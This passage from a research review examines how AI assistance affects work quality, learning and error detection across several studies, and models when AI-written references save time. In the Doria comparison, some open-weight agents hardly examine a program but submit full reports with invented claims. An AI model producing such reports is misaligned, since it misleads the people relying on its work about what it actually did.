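where *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how capable the AI is. Suppose *r* is 0.5. Out of 100 problems, a novice who can solve 20 alone can attempt 60 with AI, and an expert who can solve 80 can attempt 90. The novice gains 40 problems and the expert 10. But the model also assumes that neither can check an answer to a problem they couldn't have solved alone. If a quarter of those answers are wrong, the novice hands in 10 wrong answers among 60, and the expert two or three among 90.

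Studies of different jobs have supported each prediction. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster, and that where it improved quality, the weakest students improved most. HIIG's *Talent management in the age of generative AI* describes a study of customer service in which the most experienced staff became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. It also describes a telemarketing firm where mainly the higher-skilled staff benefited.

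*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a trial in Kenya in which AI advice improved results for successful small businesses and worsened them for weaker ones. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that after Italy banned ChatGPT, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks.

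### What carries over from live assistance

Most of this evidence comes from studies of live AI assistance. Basque and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing reference artefacts, and only novices clearly improved in it.

Findings about checking AI answers should also apply to prepared references, because readers still have to judge answers they might not have been able to produce. Someone else has already written the prompts, so findings about prompting skill should not apply. A prepared reference could therefore narrow the gap between novices and experts, but it could also widen it, because a novice who doesn't understand a summary can't ask for a simpler one.

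### Tasks beyond people's training

Brosch and colleagues gave each of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools one task from the national curriculum and two that required the skills of an early-career software or network engineer. The experiment's registration, *New Technologies and Productivity* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), specifies 20 minutes per task and lists GPT-4o and GPT-5 as the available models.

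ChatGPT raised apprentices' scores by 44 percentage points on the task from their curriculum and by 26 to 31 points on the tasks beyond their training. Apprentices may have used AI better on familiar material. But gains also tended to be larger where unaided apprentices scored lower, so the curriculum task may have left more room for improvement.

Part of the benefit came from apprentices who would otherwise have handed in nothing. AI increased the chance of submitting a real answer most on the tasks where unaided apprentices did worst. Gains did not vary systematically with earlier schooling, but they were generally larger for apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median. This difference came mainly from the self-rating questions about using AI effectively, a skill that matters less when the material is ready-made.

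In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tasks that the firm would normally give to a data scientist. They randomly assigned half of the 573 consultants who began the trial to receive GPT-4 and training in how to use it. The others received training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In total, 487 consultants completed two 90-minute tasks. The researchers compared both groups with 44 data scientists who worked without AI.

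*GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues), an earlier version of the paper, also gives results for consultants who were already comfortable with coding. The table shows how many percentage points closer each group came to the data scientists' average with GPT-4.

| Task | All consultants | Those comfortable with coding |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to clean data | 49 | 51 |
| Statistics, including checking AI output | 20 | 16 |
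| Building a predictive model | 17 | 27 |

People who could already code gained less than average on the statistics task and more than average on the predictive model. These subgroup results are less certain than the overall gains, but they suggest that who gains more depends on how good the AI is at the task. GPT-4 was good at the coding task. Consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' benchmark with it and 29% without it, according to Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) in *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, BCG's own account of the trial. On the predictive task, GPT-4 was likely to misunderstand the goal if someone pasted in the whole problem. People used to breaking a problem into parts could probably work around this more easily.

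SUFE's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* reports a similar limit. With AI, marketing staff wrote articles almost as well as web analysts, but technology specialists, who had no training in this kind of writing, scored 13% lower than both.

### Finished work that is wrong

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied whether people understood what they had made with AI. They asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to think aloud while using GitHub Copilot's agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants had 30 minutes.

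The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions said so. Participants had to create a substitute, and the agent tended to build it from the same variables it then used for prediction. For example, it might define likely leavers as people who work long hours and attend few meetings, then predict who they are from their hours and meetings. This mistake, called label leakage, can produce a model that is more than 90% accurate at predicting the substitute but provides no information about who actually leaves.

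Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of the models had label leakage. None of the 11 participants who trained those models noticed, although four of them counted as experts. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on self-reported experience. Novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete. Experts scored slightly higher for validity (59% against 50%) and much higher on questions about their own model and data (51% against 22%). But three of the eight experts scored zero on these questions, and the experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent.

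People who delegated more to AI finished more work but understood it less. One designer sent only two prompts, submitted a complete piece of work and couldn't answer any of the questions about it.

Ma and colleagues also say that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who aimed mainly to finish averaged 52% for validity, and those who aimed mainly to understand averaged 62%. Validity did not differ significantly between people who understood their work well and those who didn't. In addition, label leakage can occur only once someone has built a model, so people who got further had more chances to make this mistake.

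Participants then reviewed a ready-made notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) without AI, a task closer to checking a prepared reference. About 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly excluded people who didn't use the software under study. Nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the actual correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. More than half of participants caught most of the flaws visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with its evidence.

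### What remains when the AI is removed

After each task, Brosch and colleagues had apprentices answer four comprehension questions without AI. They found no evidence that using ChatGPT had reduced understanding, and on several tasks the apprentices who had used it did better. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports a similar result from a trial with about 100 law students.

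BCG consultants who had used ChatGPT scored much higher on the tasks than those who hadn't, but did no better on technical questions without it. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that supports the body only while someone is wearing it.

This doesn't show that AI prevented the consultants from learning. Sack and colleagues report that people who had done the coding task scored the same on the final test as people who hadn't. So 90 minutes of practice apparently taught them too little for the test to detect, and nobody had told them there would be a test. However, consultants who had used ChatGPT were worse than the others at predicting which problems it could solve, and overestimated its abilities. This is a disadvantage for anyone who has to decide which answers to check.

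Shen and Tamkin found a clearer loss in a trial for Anthropic. They randomly assigned 52 developers to use Trio, an unfamiliar programming library for running several operations at once, with or without a GPT-4o chat assistant. Both groups had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

Developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who had worked without it (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). The typical developer in the group without AI had run into three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group, so the group without AI had probably had more practice.

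The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The time limit may also have reduced the measured time saving, because four of the 26 developers without AI didn't finish the second task in time, while everyone with AI did.

Results varied greatly with how developers used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
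|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and developers chose their own approach, so those keener to learn may have asked for more explanations. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* also found signs of weaker learning among students who started with ChatGPT. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's later skill without AI was more closely related to how much they had reasoned themselves than to how often they had asked the AI for help.

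A longer trial suggests that both predictions can be right at different times. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, published in October 2026, describes a three-month randomised trial with patent lawyers. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers drafted parts of patents and criticised existing drafts, and independent raters scored the results without knowing who had used AI.

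The trial covered 133 lawyers at 11 firms, according to *Human Advancement* (2026), from the newsletter The Signal. Junior lawyers gained most while they had AI. When the lawyers later worked without it, almost all the remaining benefit was among senior lawyers, who had improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Juniors showed no average gain in skill, but more of them had high scores, and more had low scores, than in the comparison group. Senior lawyers may have learned more from the AI's suggestions because they could judge which ones were good.

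### Finding mistakes in written and generated code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well people can check code they produced with AI. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short program alone and another with a chat assistant running Qwen3-32B. For a third program, they read only the description. The researchers then planted mistakes in all three programs, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked participants to find them without AI. Participants hadn't known this test was coming.

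| Code | Planted mistakes found | Average time spent checking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The researchers combined both measures into the time taken per mistake found. All the differences between the three kinds of code were statistically significant, though the difference between code written alone and code written with AI was only just significant (p = 0.043).

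AI cut average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, but added half a minute of checking. For a small program, this is worthwhile if only time matters. But participants missed 20% of the mistakes in code written with AI, compared with 11.5% in code they had written alone, and dealing with a missed mistake can take far more than the ten minutes saved.

Memory probably explains part of the gap. Participants said they had found 59% of the mistakes in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code written with AI. This advantage might fade after a few weeks. Participants whose programs contained more of the AI's code took longer to find each mistake, as did those who copied more of the task description into their prompts.

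The unseen code, which an AI had written for two of the three tasks, is most like a draft program prepared by someone else. Participants missed a third of the mistakes in it, and about 13% of the places they marked were not mistakes. This suggests people are worse at checking a ready-made draft than one they helped to produce, though the comparison isn't exact because the unseen code had five planted mistakes instead of four.

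### Why the tests disagree

Immediate comprehension, later skill and the ability to check a summary are different abilities. Suppose an analyst reads in an AI summary that a function decrypts data using XTEA. She can explain what the function does straight afterwards, so she passes a comprehension test. She may still lack the skill to recognise XTEA in another program without a summary. She may also be unable to check the summary, and so not notice if it named the wrong algorithm.

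The apprentices' questions tested comprehension of the task they had just done. The developers' quiz included debugging, where practice matters more. Participants in the Oertel et al. and Ma et al. studies had to find flaws in particular pieces of work, which is difficult even for a skilled person who hasn't looked closely.

The comparison groups also had different resources. The apprentices without ChatGPT had no internet access, so they had little chance to learn about unfamiliar material during the task, while the developers and consultants without AI could look things up. AI may improve understanding when people would otherwise have no source of information, but reduce it when they would otherwise search for answers themselves.

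Expecting a test may matter too. According to the registration, apprentices answered comprehension questions after a first task that everyone did without AI, so they could expect more questions later. The consultants had no such warning. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people remembered less after relying on an outside aid, but the loss almost disappeared when they knew a memory test was coming.

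The models differed too. The developers used GPT-4o, while the apprentices could also use GPT-5, which may have explained things better. But better models won't necessarily improve learning, because people who run into fewer errors get less practice fixing them. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the whole task to harm learning more than their chat assistant did.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by repeating the apprentice experiment, giving everyone web search and telling only half of each group about the questions. A second test a month later, on a new task and without AI, would show whether the apprentices had kept what they learned.

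## Deciding whether to supply a reference

A manager deciding whether to give analysts AI-written summaries has to weigh the time saved against the mistakes that go unnoticed. In a simple model of this trade-off, a person doing one task spends time *c* checking the reference. If they accept it, they spend a further time *e* finishing the task, and if they reject it, they do the task from scratch in time *w*. The reference is right with probability *p*, and the person notices a wrong one with probability *d*.

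| What happens | Chance | Time after checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference is right and the person accepts it | *p* | *e* | Correct |
| It is wrong and the person notices | (1 − *p*)*d* | *w* | Correct |
| It is wrong and the person doesn't notice | (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) | *e* | Wrong |

Multiplying each time by its chance gives

expected time = *c* + *e*[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)] + *w*(1 − *p*)*d*

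final error rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

The model assumes that a reference is either right or wrong as a whole, that nobody rejects a right one, that finishing adds no new mistakes and that redone work is always correct. It also leaves out the time spent preparing the reference.

### What an error would have to cost

Suppose unaided work takes 60 minutes and is wrong 5% of the time. With a reference, checking takes 15 minutes, finishing takes 10 and redoing takes 60, and people notice 70% of wrong references. If the reference is right 80% of the time, the expected time is

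15 + 10 × 0.86 + 60 × 0.14 = 32 minutes

and 6% of the finished work is wrong. The reference saves 28 minutes per task but adds one error per hundred tasks. It therefore pays if dealing with an error costs less than 28 / 0.01 = 2,800 minutes, or about 47 hours. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this figure the break-even defect cost.

| | Time | Errors | Pays if an error costs less than |
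|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60 min | 5% | – |
| Reference right 80% of the time | 32 min | 6% | 2,800 min |
| Reference right 50% of the time | 42.5 min | 15% | 175 min |

The less accurate reference still saves time, but its limit is under three hours. A wrong summary that led a colleague to write a decryption program for the wrong algorithm could easily waste more time than that.

The 2,800-minute limit is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions because it comes from dividing by a single percentage point. If people noticed 75% of wrong references instead of 70%, the error rate would match that of unaided work, and the reference would be worth supplying however serious an error was. If they noticed 60%, the limit would drop to about 970 minutes. The limit also depends on redone work always being correct. If 5% of it were wrong, like other unaided work, the limit would fall to about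 1,650 minutes. The time saving is less sensitive. If people wrongly rejected one right reference in ten, the task would take 36 minutes instead of 32.

### When better references get less checking

People may check less as references improve. Suppose the reference is now right 90% of the time, and people cut their checking from 15 minutes to 5. If they find 70% of the mistakes in 15 minutes, and each minute they find the same fraction of those that remain, they find about 33% in 5 minutes.

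| Reference right | Checking time | Wrong references noticed | Total time | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 min | 70% | 32 min | 6% |
| 90% | 15 min | 70% | 28.5 min | 3% |
| 90% | 5 min | 33% | 16.7 min | 6.7% |

The better reference contains half as many mistakes, but when people check it less, slightly more errors reach the finished work. The shorter check saves about 12 minutes, which is worthwhile only if an error in the finished work wastes less than about 320 minutes.

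Checking less can be reasonable. Lijo works out how long someone should check if they know the true error rate and want to minimise total time, including the time lost to missed mistakes. As the model improves, this person checks for less time and lets mistakes through at a constant rate, so the work gets faster but not more accurate. Eventually, checking is no longer worthwhile. If a mistake takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with when missed, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts are wrong.

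People can lose time if they misjudge the error rate. With the same numbers, someone who thinks mistakes are ten times rarer than they are can appear to save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes once the missed mistakes are counted. This applies when more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short company briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the truth. People may not behave the same way, but the experiment shows that a misleading accuracy claim can cause a reviewer to miss errors.

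This gives managers a reason to make checking faster as well as buy a better AI. In Lijo's model, faster checking means fewer missed mistakes, while a more accurate AI mainly saves time.

### When AI alone is the better choice

Checking the reference also has to be better than accepting it as it stands. In the example with *p* = 0.8, accepting every reference unchecked would take 10 minutes per task and leave 20% of the work wrong. Checking adds 22 minutes per task and removes 14 errors per hundred tasks, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than about 157 minutes.

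Human review can use up most of the time that AI saves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, considers a workflow in which an expert reviews the model's output and does the task by hand if the output isn't good enough. The tasks took experts seven hours on average. OpenAI announced that models could complete them roughly 100 times faster than experts, but as Lijo points out, the paper's figure for GPT-5 is 1.12 to 1.39 times once review and redoing are included. Even if every output had been perfect, review time would have capped the speed-up at 3.6 times. Newer models' work should need redoing less often, but the speed-up can't pass that limit unless review gets faster too.

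Editing can also make good output worse, which the simple model rules out by assuming that nobody rejects a right reference. Suppose an editor fixes a share *h* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Editing improves accuracy only if

(1 − *p*)*h* > *ps*

When a model is right 80% of the time, an editor who fixes 40% of its wrong answers can spoil up to 10% of its right ones before doing net harm. When the model is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 2%. So an editor who improved the answers of last year's model could worsen those of a more accurate model this year without changing how they work.

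In Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, AI clearly outperformed physicians. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The system starts with a short case summary, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. The answers and test results come from the full case file, or are realistic inventions where the file has none. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's system was right 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

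Suppose a physician reviewed the system's diagnoses and corrected 36% of the wrong ones. By the formula, accuracy would fall if the physician also changed more than about 7% of the right ones. The 36% may be optimistic, because the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder than average. However, the physicians were generalists working alone, and the cases were simulations. The scores don't measure how well physicians would do if they could see the system's diagnosis, or whether patients would be better off.

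Doria and colleagues' October 2026 comparison concerns the kind of work that code summaries support. It used the same two programs as Basque and colleagues' experiment. The people are ranked by points per minute, and the scores are out of seven.

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
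| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The top ten people averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 46.6 on Secrets, compared with about 11 for the three best models. Some of those people probably had AI help, since everyone in the original experiment had it for one of the two programs.

A typical analyst reviewing a report by one of these models would be checking work more than two points better than their own. They might still improve it, because checking a claim against the code is easier than working it out from scratch. Doria and colleagues didn't have anyone edit the agents' reports, so their data can't show whether analysts would improve them.

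The choice of model matters a great deal, because the other six did much worse. Seventeen runs scored zero, and in about 70% of those the agent hardly examined the program but still submitted a full report with invented claims. All of these came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Checking a log of the functions an agent opened would catch most such reports before an analyst spent time on them. The two programs were also small. In some groups of real-world software, up to 39% of programs were too large for even a one-million-token context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

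Experiments that did combine people and AI give reason for caution. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Malone and a colleague, described by MIT Sloan, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). AI may still have helped people in these experiments, because a person with AI can do better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. Combinations did better when people were more accurate than the AI, and when the task was creating content rather than making decisions. That is somewhat encouraging for drafts and less so for labels or lists of faults. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI now outperforms people on many more tasks.

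Part of the problem is that people combine two opinions badly. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research in which radiologists did not measurably improve when they had help from a capable AI. They gave its predictions too little weight and double-counted evidence that both they and the AI had used.

Suppose a person and a model each give well-calibrated probabilities, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will do worse in some situations than the less accurate of the two, unless it practically always follows the same one. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't apply to a reader who goes back to the code or the image, which is one reason to spend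 review time checking the evidence instead of judging whether the answer sounds right.

If AI alone is more accurate than a person editing its output, a manager can have people audit a random sample, or test the riskiest claims, instead of revising everything. If the law or a client still requires someone to approve each piece of work, the manager should count the reviewer's time as time spent on accountability and not assume that it improves accuracy.

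### From a task to a job

A large saving on one task can be a small saving on a job. Suppose reporting fills 20% of a radiologist's working hours, and drafts cut reporting time by 24%, as in Acosta and colleagues' pilot. The drafts free

0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8%

of working hours, or just under two hours in a 40-hour week. Even a tool that eliminated reporting entirely would free only 20%. If suitable drafts exist for only half of the reporting work, the saving falls to 2.4%.

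Time lost to extra errors also has to be subtracted from the time saved, even if someone else loses it. If an error takes up 600 minutes, the reference that is right 80% of the time saves 22 minutes instead of 28, and the one that is right half the time loses 42.5 minutes instead of saving 17.5.

The percentage has to be the change in total hours, which can differ from the average percentage change per task. Suppose a reference lengthens nine tasks from 10 minutes to 12 each and shortens a tenth from 200 minutes to 120. The average change per task is a 14% increase, but total time falls by 21%, from 290 minutes to 228. Lijo recommends comparing totals for this reason.

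An average also can't show which tasks should get a reference. Developers in METR's 2025 trial did each task once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI may have helped on as few as 3% or as many as 82% of the tasks. A manager who suspects that references help only with certain kinds of work should name those kinds in advance and, within each, compare times with and without a reference.

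### A short pilot

A pilot can replace the invented numbers with measured ones.

1. Choose one kind of task. Write down what counts as an error, how many minutes an error costs, and the smallest time saving worth having.
2. Have the model produce references for about 100 past tasks with known answers, and score them. This estimates *p* and shows how AI alone would do. In the example above, if an error costs 600 minutes, the reference pays only when *p* is above about 70%, so a low score can end the pilot before it takes up anyone's working time.
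3. Randomly assign new tasks to be done with the reference or with only what people normally use, and time all of the work.
4. Ask someone who doesn't know which tasks had a reference to audit the finished work from both groups.
5. Tell staff that a few references will contain planted mistakes, and count how many they catch. This estimates *d*. Correct any missed ones before the work is used.
6. Calculate the time saved and the extra errors, and compare the break-even cost with the figure from step 1.

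About 145 tasks in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 15%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,300 in each group, so a pilot can rule out serious harm but not a small loss of accuracy. The estimates of *p* and *d* are a better guide to small differences than the audit alone, though they are also uncertain.

Before the first task, the team should agree on its stopping rules, including which errors, such as a missed cancer, would make it stop at once. It could also pause if the auditor finds six or more errors in the first 40 tasks with a reference. That would happen about 1% of the time at a true error rate of 5% and 57% of the time at 15%. At the planned end, the team should withdraw the reference if the saving is below the minimum or if losses from errors exceed the break-even figure.

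The team needs much more evidence before it stops checking a reference that works. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in *n* references are wrong, it needs about 3*n* audited references in a row with no mistakes. That means about 60 for an error rate below 5%, and about 300 for one below 1%. The count starts again if the provider changes the model or people start using the model for a different kind of task.
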